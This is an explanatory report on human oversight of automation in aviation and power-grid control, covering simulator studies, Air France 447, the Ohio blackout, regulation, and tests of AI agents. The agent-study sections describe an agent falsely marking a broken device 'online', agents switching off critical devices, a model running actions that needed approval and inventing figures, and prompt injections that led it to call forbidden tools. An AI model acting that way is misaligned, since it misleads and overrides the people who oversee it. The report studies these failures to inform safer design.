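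The pilots also faced three instrument faults, with the usual warning messages switched off. Nearly all of them said something was wrong, but many did not work out what to do. When the altimeter in front of them lagged, 75% followed it away from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots set it off at least four times.

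About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. When the computer handled navigation, 20% of the answers were unrelated to the flight, compared with 5% when the pilots navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following the computer's work and so lost the skill of navigating themselves. But tired or less able pilots might both daydream more and make more mistakes. The study did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so it could not measure how much skill they had lost.

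Training did not clearly help, since pilots who said they practised confusing instrument failures at their airlines did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had argued that a simulator cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

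### What more automation costs when it fails

A 2014 meta-analysis compared the benefits and drawbacks of automation across 18 experiments, including the life-support study. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of a system by how much they automated and by how well people performed with them. A correlation of +1 between the two rankings would mean that performance improved with every increase in automation, and −1 that it worsened with every increase.

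| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help in normal operation but make recovery from a breakdown harder. Recovery seemed to suffer most when a system went beyond analysing information and chose an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation between automation and performance was +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

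The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. It seems to come from only two experiments, both by Manzey's group in Berlin, because the other four have no result for manual work after a breakdown. The group described the effect in the life-support study as weak. The method also used only ranks, so a small loss of performance counted as much as a large one. Most of the 18 experiments used students, although the three with experts did not show a clearly different pattern.

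Jamieson and Skraaning, the critics of the four-function model, also doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex workplace. They share Perrow's view that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind rather than degree, and would rather derive design principles from observation. The experiments are therefore good evidence that takeovers can go wrong, but we can't use them to predict how often this will happen in a particular cockpit or control room.

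### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not fly without reliable speed readings, so it disconnected, and the two copilots had to take over while the captain was resting.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
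| 02:02 | The captain left the cockpit for his rest |
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls began to pull the nose up |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning started and sounded almost continuously for 54 seconds |
| About 02:11:10 | The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall |
| About 02:11:42 | The captain returned, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
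| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hit the sea |

Apart from the speed readings, the aircraft was working. It would have stayed under control if the pilots had kept the nose and engine power near their normal cruise settings, and the readings returned within about a minute. Instead the pilot climbed until the wings stalled. When the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand, the flight-control software had also switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling.

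The warnings then became misleading. At very low measured speeds, the software treated the readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. France's accident investigator, the BEA, concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed information. It also found that neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

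Several other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and flown on safely, so the handover did not make the accident inevitable. But the simulator results suggest that the Air France pilots were not unusually incompetent. Nearly all of Casner's pilots also followed false speed readings until they nearly stalled, even though their cockpit was quieter and they were in no real danger.

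### Silent alarms in Ohio

The copilots of Air France 447 had too many warnings, while operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, had none before the North American blackout of 14 August 2003 because the alarm software in their control room had stopped working. Their screens did not show that it had failed.

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stopped working |
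| 14:27 | A major line disconnected and reconnected without an alarm; a neighbouring company phoned about it a few minutes later |
| 14:54 | The backup computer for the alarms also failed |
| 15:05 | A major line touched a tree and disconnected |
| 15:32 | A second major line disconnected |
| 15:41 | A third major line disconnected |
| 15:42 | An operator told the computer staff that something was seriously wrong |
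| 16:06 | Another major line disconnected, and the failure began to spread beyond Ohio |

In the 88 minutes between 14:14 and 15:42, the operators treated the lack of alarms as evidence that the grid was healthy, which is a less obvious form of automation bias. Neighbouring companies and the regional coordinator phoned about problems, but the operators saw nothing on their screens to confirm them. The company's computer staff knew that the servers had failed. They restarted them at about 15:08 but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

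The regional coordinator could not provide a reliable second opinion because its own program for estimating the state of the grid had been unreliable since shortly after noon. An analyst fixed one of the problems but forgot to switch the program back to automatic operation.

About 50 million people lost power in the wider blackout. American and Canadian investigators concluded that operators could have prevented it by disconnecting at least 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before the line failed at 16:06. The operators had the time and authority to do this, but did not know they needed to.

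A simple device could have revealed the fault, such as a separate clock that received a signal from the alarm software every minute and sounded if the signal stopped. Bainbridge had recommended "alarms on alarms" for such cases twenty years earlier, and wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". She also warned that automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

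### When people do harm and when they save a flight

People can also make a reliable machine perform worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which performance fell when operators received help from a computer, because they still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added work. The TCAS surveys found that pilots sometimes ignore a correct advisory because they believe they can see the other aircraft.

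Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding a person tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than people, but the combination tended to beat both when people were better. Most of these tasks were not emergencies, and average performance is weak evidence about rare failures. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that adding a human approver to every automatic action makes it safer.

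*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a paper on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's website, argues that safety specialists often treat variation in what people do as a problem to eliminate, even though few of their own solutions would work without people's ability to adapt.

In January 2009 an Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese soon after leaving New York and lost almost all thrust from both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger decided he could not reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the collision. All 155 people on board survived. No automatic system on the aircraft could have chosen the river, although its flight-control software helped by preventing a stall. In simulations, pilots who turned back immediately could sometimes reach an airport, but the attempt failed when investigators added a more realistic 35 seconds for recognising the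 problem and deciding what to do.

In November 2010 an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst after take-off from Singapore, and fragments damaged many of the aircraft's systems. The crew received dozens of warning messages, some calling for actions that made little sense given the damage. They entered a holding pattern and spent about 50 minutes working through the messages. They also tested how the aircraft handled before landing safely with 469 people on board.

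Unlike the Air France crew, both of these crews knew at once that they had a serious mechanical failure. The New York copilot was already flying by hand when the birds struck, and the Qantas crew had time and an aircraft that stayed controllable. Stories like these are also a biased sample, since nobody reports every small error that pilots correct on an ordinary day. Accident reports are biased the other way because they leave out the takeovers that worked. We can't tell from either whether people prevent more accidents than they cause.

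### Why Europe still requires two pilots

Some aircraft manufacturers and airlines have wanted to leave one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests, instead of carrying extra pilots on long flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of this idea and of flights with only one pilot. The study, which ended in 2025, found too little evidence that either would be as safe, with current cockpits, as having two pilots at the controls.

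Its reasons resemble the problems in the experiments. A lone pilot may get drowsy or lose consciousness without anybody noticing, and has no colleague to catch mistakes. In an emergency, the pilot has to fly, diagnose the fault and talk to air traffic control alone. The resting pilot may need many minutes after waking to think clearly. The controls would also be unattended whenever the lone pilot used the toilet.

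On Air France 447, the captain took more than a minute and a half to return to the cockpit, and the aircraft was already in a deep stall when he arrived. Two pilots were at the controls, so the accident also shows that a second person does not guarantee safety. Systems such as Garmin's Autoland could reduce the danger when a pilot loses consciousness, but they do not replace a colleague who questions a bad decision. EASA's conclusion applies only to current cockpits, and better pilot monitoring or more capable automation could change it.

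### What makes a takeover workable

Whether a person can take over in time depends on how quickly the failure develops. Bainbridge recommended automatic protection for failures that develop in only a few seconds. If a plant can run safely for several minutes, operators can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. Between these extremes, a well-rehearsed response can give a person more time to find the problem. For example, a pilot who gets a false reading sets a known nose angle and engine power before looking for the cause.

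Designers can compare how much time an operator has to decide with how long operators actually take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overloaded power line leaves the operator five minutes to choose a remedy. If operators in realistic exercises need six minutes to notice the alarm, understand it and choose, the takeover will usually fail. The company could install an earlier alarm or a faster remedy, or let an automatic controller reduce the load slightly while the operator thinks. It should base this comparison on slower operators' times, because an average doesn't show how long they need.

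The machine should also leave the system in a state that will stay safe for a while when it hands over control. Autoland kept flying while the King Air pilots decided what to do, whereas the Air France autopilot disconnected. Where stopping is cheap and simple, Bainbridge advised shutting down automatically instead of relying on a person to take over. An AI agent that manages a database might undo an unfinished change before it calls for help, because stopping halfway may be worse than finishing or never starting.

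A supervisor needs to see what the machine is trying to do and whether it is still working. The Ohio operators needed a sign that their alarms had failed, and the Air France pilots needed one clear message about their airspeed instead of a series of confusing warnings. Bainbridge added that if people must check individual decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. For an AI agent that takes hundreds of actions a minute, this could mean slowing it down or asking people to check only a few important actions.

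Practice has to include surprises and failures of the automation, preferably without warning. Pilots can keep their hands-on skills with occasional manual flying, but they seem to need more frequent practice at diagnosing problems and keeping track of the flight. Bainbridge noted that, ironically, operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they almost never have to intervene. Employers may be least willing to pay for training on those systems.

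Some people in every experiment caught the machine's error, so *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a set of slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, is too strong as a general rule when it claims that people who are out of the loop cannot effectively overcome the limits of AI. But an organisation that has not tested its own supervisors with realistic failures and deadlines has little reason to count on them, and should limit what the machine can do as though nobody were watching.

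## What is AI allowed to do in control rooms and aviation today?

Grid operators and aviation authorities mostly do not let AI act, which avoids relying on supervisors to catch its mistakes. The learned systems in daily use supply information, and a person decides what to do with it. Learned systems that choose and carry out actions exist mainly in simulations.

| Use | Stage | What the AI may do |
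|---|---|---|
| Forecasting battery charge and flexible demand in Texas | Daily use | Supply a forecast |
| Inspecting power lines from drone pictures | Daily use | Label possible defects |
| Finding wrong prices in the Texas electricity market | In development in 2025 | Flag a suspect price |
| Watching Heathrow's runway through cameras | Trial in 2019 | Tell the controller that an aircraft has left the runway |
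| Answering operators' questions about the Greek grid | Simulation | Run studies, some only after approval |
| Relieving overloaded lines | Simulation | Switch lines and change power stations' output |
| Restoring a house after a power cut | Simulated devices | Control any device without asking |

### What grid operators say they use

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning tools already in use at the grid operator, which manages about 90% of the electricity demand in Texas. One forecasts how much energy the state's batteries will hold, and the other forecasts how much power large, flexible customers will draw. Both update hourly and forecast from two hours to a week ahead. They average the results of several models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some kinds of extreme weather.

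ERCOT was also developing a tool to find wrong market prices. Most of these errors come from bad data in the program that sets how much power stations produce. The existing check uses fixed rules, and some errors could stay hidden for more than six months. Restricting AI to advice is therefore an incomplete safeguard, because a wrong forecast fed into an automatic program can change what power stations do without anyone's approval.

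The ERCOT paper describes language models that recommend load shedding in an emergency only as a future possibility. Adoption has been slow, partly because engineers hesitate to trust models whose reasoning they cannot follow. Much of ERCOT's data is incomplete or scattered, few of its staff know how to build machine-learning systems, and security standards limit its use of cloud computing. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, also says that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

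Dziho (2026) lists other uses in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for Texas RE, the regional body that monitors the Texas grid for NERC. Utilities use machine learning to inspect lines from drones, track trees near lines in satellite pictures, and estimate how much current a line can safely carry in the present weather. Estimating a line's limit needs the most care, because operators may load the line up to whatever limit the software gives them. Dziho calls AI a tool and "not a replacement for engineers or operators".

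### NERC's three modes

In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations that distinguishes three modes. In decision support, the AI supplies analysis and the operator decides. As a co-pilot, it works alongside the operator. In active control, it operates the grid itself. In NERC's view, the operator should have the final say.

NERC is less strict with load-shedding relays, which act without waiting for an operator, than with learned systems, though planners can test a relay's one fixed action more easily. If an operator must have the final say over everything a learned system does, the system can only do tasks that leave a person time to respond, which excludes the fastest grid protection.

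NERC also advises that AI should defer to a person when conditions fall outside its operating envelope, the range for which engineers designed and tested it. This seems prudent because nobody knows how a learned system will behave in conditions that are new to it. But NERC warns in the same white paper that handovers tend to come at the worst moments. A grid leaves its normal range during storms and multiple failures, when the operator is busiest.

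Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agent keeps power lines within their limits and its developers have tested it for the loss of any one line. A storm disconnects two lines within a minute, and a third is overloaded. The agent hands control to a human operator, who has nine minutes to choose a remedy for the overloaded line. An operator who has been following the storm closely may need only four minutes, but one who hasn't been involved may need twelve.

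The advice therefore works only if the agent hands over early enough. It could alert the operator after the first line fails, while the grid is still within its operating limits, and keep the loads steady while the operator catches up. If the agent hands over only when the grid reaches those limits, this protects its developers from blame for a bad action more reliably than it protects the grid.

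The agent, or something monitoring it, also has to recognise when it has reached the boundary. Dziho built a small learned system to predict which points on a test network were at risk of abnormal voltage. It missed 5 of the 21 points at risk and gave false alarms for 2 of the 24 normal ones. Dziho presented it as a teaching example based on a single snapshot, with no line failures, so commercial tools may do much better. A monitor that missed about a quarter of dangerous cases would often leave the agent in charge when a human was needed.

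### Switching power lines in simulation

Active control by learned systems has a longer history in research than in control rooms. In 2019 the French transmission operator RTE began a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. Contestants wrote programs that controlled a simulated grid in five-minute steps. The programs could switch lines and rearrange connections inside substations, and in later contests they could also change the output of power stations. A run ended early if the simulated grid collapsed.

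Many of the leading entries used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that earned more. The method suits a simulator because simulated blackouts do no harm. Switching is also attractive on a real grid because rerouting power costs much less than paying power stations to change their output, but there are far too many possible arrangements for operators to compare by hand.

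The contests' scores combined blackouts with running costs, so they don't show how often a program failed. One contest in 2021 also rewarded programs for alerting an operator before they got into trouble, and limited how many alerts they could send. It directly tested whether a learned system can identify when to defer to a human, since a program would score badly if it sent alerts constantly or never.

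Later work casts some doubt on how much learning contributes. In a 2023 paper, *Managing power grids through topology actions*, Malte Lehna and colleagues compared a learned program with a rule-based one. They improved the rule-based program by 27%, mainly by making it prefer arrangements that could survive the loss of another line. The two then performed about equally well, although the learned program needed less computing time. Where fixed rules perform as well, their predictability is a strong reason to use them unless the learned program's speed matters.

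### A language model in the control room

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a test of an assistant with much less authority than the contest programs. The assistant works on a computer model of the Greek transmission grid that uses historical measurements. An operator types a question, such as how many limits the grid exceeded at a certain hour, and a language model picks from nine tools to answer it. The tools can retrieve data and notifications, describe the network, run simulations and start forecasts, but none of them can switch equipment.

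Separate software checks every request from the model and enforces four rules:

1. The model can use only the approved tools.
2. It can take only a limited number of steps per question, normally five.
3. It needs the operator's approval for three of the tools, which simulate line failures or start forecasts.
4. Every number in the results must come from a tool or from the checked request, not from the model.

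In the standard configuration, an approval request expires after five minutes, so nothing happens if no one responds. This does no harm when the request is for a simulation.

The model successfully completed 93.7% of 590 runs (118 tasks, five times each), and the software enforced all four rules in every run. Under simulated attacks, such as requests with hidden instructions, the model called a forbidden tool 15 times, and the software blocked each call. The software also enforced the rules with three other language models. The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds, so they would add little delay to a decision that takes minutes.

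When the researchers removed the checking software, the same model carried out all 45 requests that should have waited for approval. The test's design partly guaranteed this result, because without the software the model had no approval step to follow. The effect on its answers is more informative. The evidence supported the numbers in only 39% of them, and the model made up values when the data for a question was missing.

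The software could also still fail occasionally, despite a perfect record in 590 runs. If it failed in 0.5% of runs, there would be about a 5% chance (0.995^590) of seeing no failures. Many of the tasks were variations on the same request, so the runs tested fewer than 590 different situations. The experiment also assumed that nobody had tampered with the checking software.

In three runs, the user asked for a simulation of two line failures and the model proposed simulating only one. The software correctly held the proposal for approval but could not detect that a line was missing. A test script stood in for the operator throughout, so the experiment could not show whether a busy person would have noticed. In this system, the mistake would waste a simulation or give false reassurance. If the same approval screen controlled circuit breakers, a tired operator could approve switching the wrong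 equipment, and the record would show that every rule had worked.

A simple program that matched requests to tools by fixed rules completed 77.4% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 92.5% for the language model with its rule-based checks. The language model was better at understanding varied requests and combining tools, but its safety record was due to those checks.

### Household agents as grid operators

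*Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) gave language models far more authority over much less important equipment. Each AI agent managed the same simulated house through real home-automation software. It had more than 90 tools and did not need approval to act. Before a power cut, it could charge an electric car. During the cut, it had to ration the car's battery and keep critical devices running, such as a fridge or a medical device. Afterwards, it had to find at least one fault and return every device to its earlier state.

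The experiment combined nine models, 15 sets of starting conditions and three warning times (four hours, one hour or none). The researchers ran each combination with two prompts, for a total of 810 runs. The first prompt told the agent to restore the house the way a grid operator restores a network, starting with critical devices. An optimisation program wrote the second, longer prompt using practice runs on other simulated houses.

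| Model | Faults fixed, first prompt | Faults fixed, second prompt | Critical demand met, first prompt | Critical demand met, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 96% | 94% | 93% | 77% |
| qwen3.8-27b | 94% | 94% | 84% | 62% |
| gpt-5-mini | 81% | 89% | 96% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56% | 29% | 95% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37% | 4% | 92% | 94% |
| gpt-5-nano | 20% | 13% | 93% | 89% |

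The best agents fixed nearly every fault, but the second prompt made six of the nine models worse at something more important, supplying the power that critical devices needed. Those six also kept more charge in the car, so the new prompt would have looked like an improvement to anyone who checked only the car's battery. When there was no warning, the share of critical demand that qwen3.8-27b met fell from 75% to 47%.

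In one case, a smart plug for a television did not reconnect after a power cut. The gpt-5-mini agent sent a message that marked the plug as "online", then treated that status as proof that it had fixed the fault. Its instructions forbade it to restart the home-automation software or delete anything, but they did not forbid this. A false status is especially dangerous because it hides the fault from the next person or program that checks, much as the silent alarms in Ohio hid the failing grid.

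Another agent turned off a fridge labelled as critical. A third treated a disaster warning as a software fault and started writing a bug report. The deepseek-v4.1-flash agent correctly learned not to charge the car while the car was powering the house, but kept applying the rule after the electricity came back.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez give examples of these failures but do not count how often each kind occurred. Seven of the nine models were open models, which the researchers included because they can run in a house without an internet connection. More capable models might make fewer mistakes, but the results are still a reason not to give an agent dozens of tools and rely on a prompt to list what it must not do.

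*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on agents for power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. It found the same weaknesses in all four fields: few safety guarantees for unfamiliar conditions, no standard tests of trustworthiness, and inadequate human oversight.

### EASA's levels of AI

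Aviation has many automatic systems that act alone, but those that take control in emergencies, such as the F-16's ground-collision system, follow fixed rules. For machine-learning systems, EASA has a separate scale based on how much authority the person keeps. The scale in its 2024 guidance has three levels, each split into two parts.

| Level | What the AI does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
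| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person choose an action | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts while the person supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts alone, but alerts a person when necessary | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

The scale broadly follows the four functions in Parasuraman's model. The important change is from Level 2A to 2B, where the person stops directing each decision and starts watching for bad ones. Level 3A has the same weakness as NERC's advice about the operating envelope, because both rely on someone who has not been supervising closely to respond to an alert.

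EASA published its first formal proposal for AI rules in November 2025 and accepted comments until February 2026. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2 and leaves level 3 for later, so it doesn't give companies a route to approval for a fully autonomous learned system in an airliner. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation, such as aircraft design and air traffic management.

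A trial at London's Heathrow Airport is an example of the lowest level. The control tower is 87 metres high, and its top is sometimes in low cloud while the runways below are clear. Controllers then have to use radar to tell when an aircraft has left the runway, so they leave more time between landings, and the airport loses about 20% of its landing capacity. In 2019 NATS, which provides the airport's air traffic control, began testing a machine-learning system that monitors the runway through cameras and alerts the controller when each aircraft has left it.

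The controller still decides whether the next aircraft may land. But if the controller cannot see the runway, that decision depends heavily on the AI's report, and a false "clear" could lead to a collision. NATS first ran the system on tens of thousands of arrivals without using it to control traffic, so engineers could count its mistakes safely. The trial suggests that a level 1 system may also need strong evidence of reliability, since a controller with full authority is still poorly protected from the AI's mistakes without another way to check the runway.

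NATS has also worked with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter on AI agents that direct aircraft themselves. The agents learned to do this in a simulated copy of English airspace.

### What Europe's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to be able to oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. These include safety components used to manage and operate the electricity supply, as Mylonas and colleagues note. The Act's introduction describes such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. An AI program that detects dangerous overloads would probably qualify. It is less clear whether the definition covers a program that runs the grid in normal conditions, although its mistakes could be just as serious.

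Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a system's design to let its overseers understand its limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. It does not require a person to approve every action. Oversight measures should suit the risk and the system's degree of autonomy, so a human on the loop could be enough when there is time to intervene. The article does not specify whether being able to reverse an action afterwards would be enough for a learned system that acts as fast as a protective relay.

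Gaube, Langer and colleagues argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to correct it. Without both, they warn, oversight can create an illusion of control in which people are responsible for harm they cannot prevent. A stop button would formally meet part of Article 14, but it would not have helped the Ohio operators, who did not know anything was wrong.

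The duty does not yet apply to high-risk systems. It was due to cover those in electricity supply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it. The National Law Review reported that month that the duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, including electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own European safety laws, such as lifts.

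The Act applies to aircraft mostly through aviation law. The European Commission must take Article 14 and the other high-risk requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules, and EASA's proposal is part of that work.

### Where American rules are silent

American grid rules have no equivalent of Article 14. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq (2026), no state utility commission had specifically addressed utilities' operational use of AI by August 2026. Arizona had opened the only formal examination, which asked utilities how they used AI in forecasting, procurement and planning. It did not cover what AI may do in a control room during an emergency.

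Existing rules still apply to what an AI system does. If its decision breaks a NERC reliability standard, the company may face a penalty, though Mondaq leaves open whether regulators would handle the violation exactly like one caused by a human. Security standards also require companies to control who can access important grid computers and to assess changes to them, which could be difficult if a supplier updates its model often. But a company can meet these standards without deciding which actions the AI may take alone, or what it should do if nobody answers.

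Federal guidance in both fields fills some of the gap, but it is not legally binding. *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* (Wills) summarises the US cybersecurity agency's principles for using AI with industrial equipment, which begin with understanding the technology and considering whether to use it. In aviation, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out principles and plans for future work.

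American law is also unclear about who pays when an AI system damages equipment or causes a blackout. An injured party might sue the supplier for a defective product or the power company for poor testing and supervision. Mondaq adds that ordinary insurance policies may exclude losses caused by AI. A power company that lets an AI agent act without approval may therefore find out only in court whether this was allowed and, if not, how much it must pay.

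## What evidence would justify letting a learned system act alone?

American grid rules do not specify how much evidence a company needs before an AI system may act without approval. Since the 1960s, aviation has had a scale for ordinary equipment that bases the required evidence on how much harm a failure could do. The scale does not suit learned systems well, because much of the usual evidence comes from knowing how engineers wrote the software.

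### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers of large aircraft, gives a maximum probability for each class of failure.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
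| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to cope | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The figure of one in a billion comes from rough arithmetic by British officials around the time of Concorde. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left one per ten million hours for all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, which is one per billion hours. The target therefore applies to one kind of failure, such as the loss of all flight controls, not to the whole aircraft.

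An aircraft system must do more than meet the numerical limit on failure probability. No single fault may cause a catastrophe, and the FAA will not accept a calculation that a failure is sufficiently improbable if experience shows that it can happen.

The severity rating matters as much as the probability of failure. Boeing rated MCAS "major" on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly. That rating allowed a failure probability 10,000 times higher than a "catastrophic" rating would have. The FAA now tells manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning and can respond in time, and it considers the probability of crew error infeasible to calculate. A manufacturer therefore can't justify a weak system by claiming, for example, that its human supervisor will catch 99% of the mistakes.

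### Why testing cannot reach the target

Suppose a system runs for *n* hours without failing. If it fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of such a clean test is e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5% when *λn* is about 3, which gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

**Failure rate ≤ 3 / n**

After 3,000 hours without a failure, a tester can claim a failure rate below one in 1,000 hours. To claim a rate below one in a billion hours, the tester needs three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one unit. If the system fails once during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

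In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion by calculating how long testers would wait for the first failure. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

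Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take hundreds of thousands of years of testing.

Aircraft in service accumulate hours faster, but testing a system on them exposes passengers to the risk of failure. A hypothetical fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would accumulate 30 million hours annually. A year without a failure would support a claim of one failure in ten million hours. That is enough for hazardous failures, but the standard for catastrophic failures is a hundred times stricter.

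The formula rests on generous assumptions: the failure rate stays constant, somebody notices every failure, and the software does not change. Strictly speaking, the count restarts from zero whenever a supplier retrains or updates a learned system.

The tests must also resemble real use, which is the hardest assumption to satisfy. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Waymo recalled its driverless cars in December 2025 because a software fault could make them pass stopped school buses. By then the cars had driven many millions of miles on public roads, but few of those miles involved a stopped school bus.

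A thousand computers, each running a simulation a thousand times faster than real time, could simulate 340,000 years of flying in about four months. But the result would support the claim about real flights only if the simulator correctly reproduced events that happen less than once in a billion hours, and nobody has enough records of such events to check that. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* points out that testing can set a useful upper limit on dangerous failures. That limit is not low enough, though, for the most critical aircraft software.

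### What fills the gap for ordinary software

Manufacturers fill most of the gap with evidence about how engineers developed the software. The FAA recognises a standard called DO-178 for this purpose, and expects more rigour when a failure would do more harm. Engineers write down what the software must do, then trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test that checks it. Other engineers review the work. For the most critical software, tests must also exercise every decision in the code, so that a rare event doesn't trigger a branch that was never tested.

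This work does not produce a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development records, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that developers of the most critical software do not usually supply a numerical demonstration. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini described the expensive analyses behind such safety claims as "so often wrong".

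The best argument for the certification process is that aircraft designed under it have been acceptably safe in service, which is why the FAA has kept the Concorde-era safety targets. But a dangerous specification can still pass, as MCAS's did.

Engineers also use independent channels, as with grid relays. The channels protect well against broken hardware but less well against programming mistakes. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed on about 0.07% of inputs, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have by chance.

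Such shared mistakes can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred-year test would probably still not reveal it.

### Which steps fail for learned systems

Engineers can require a camera system to detect any aircraft on a runway, but they can't describe what every aircraft looks like in every kind of light. The training pictures take the place of that description. As a result, nobody can trace a requirement such as "detect an aircraft in fog" to particular numbers inside the network, the way an engineer can trace a requirement to lines of code in conventional software.

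Code review and testing lose much of their value with neural networks. The code is a short program that multiplies and adds, and it looks the same for a good network and a bad one. A single picture may run almost every line, so a test suite can cover all the code but almost none of the situations that matter. Two networks with different designs may also share a blind spot, for example if they learned from the same pictures and none showed a snow-covered runway.

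Engineers can still verify the computer and the program that runs the network, keep the network unchanged in service, and check whether the training data cover the full range of operating conditions. EASA's guidance calls this kind of work "learning assurance". It is good evidence that the developers were careful, but weaker evidence of how the system will behave in a situation missing from their data.

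### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Runtime assurance is a way to use a learned controller without proving it correct. Engineers place a simple, verified monitor between the controller and the machine, and the monitor replaces any command that would be unsafe. Auto-GCAS does much the same on the F-16, with a human pilot in the role of the complex controller. With a learned controller, the cycle is as follows:

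1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts what state the aircraft or grid would be in shortly after carrying it out.
3. The monitor checks whether a simple fallback could still reach safety from that state.
4. If it could, the command goes ahead. If not, the fallback takes over at once, while it still has room to work.
5. The learned controller regains control only after the danger has clearly passed, so that the two do not keep switching back and forth.

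The monitor only has to check whether the system could still reach a safe state after carrying out the command, not whether the command is a good one. This is a much easier question, and engineers can often answer it with a short calculation.

In an invented example, a drone is flying at 20 metres per second towards a boundary it must not cross. Its fallback is to brake at 4 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 400 / 8 = 50 metres. Engineers add 10 metres for errors in the measured position. The monitor checks a new command every second.

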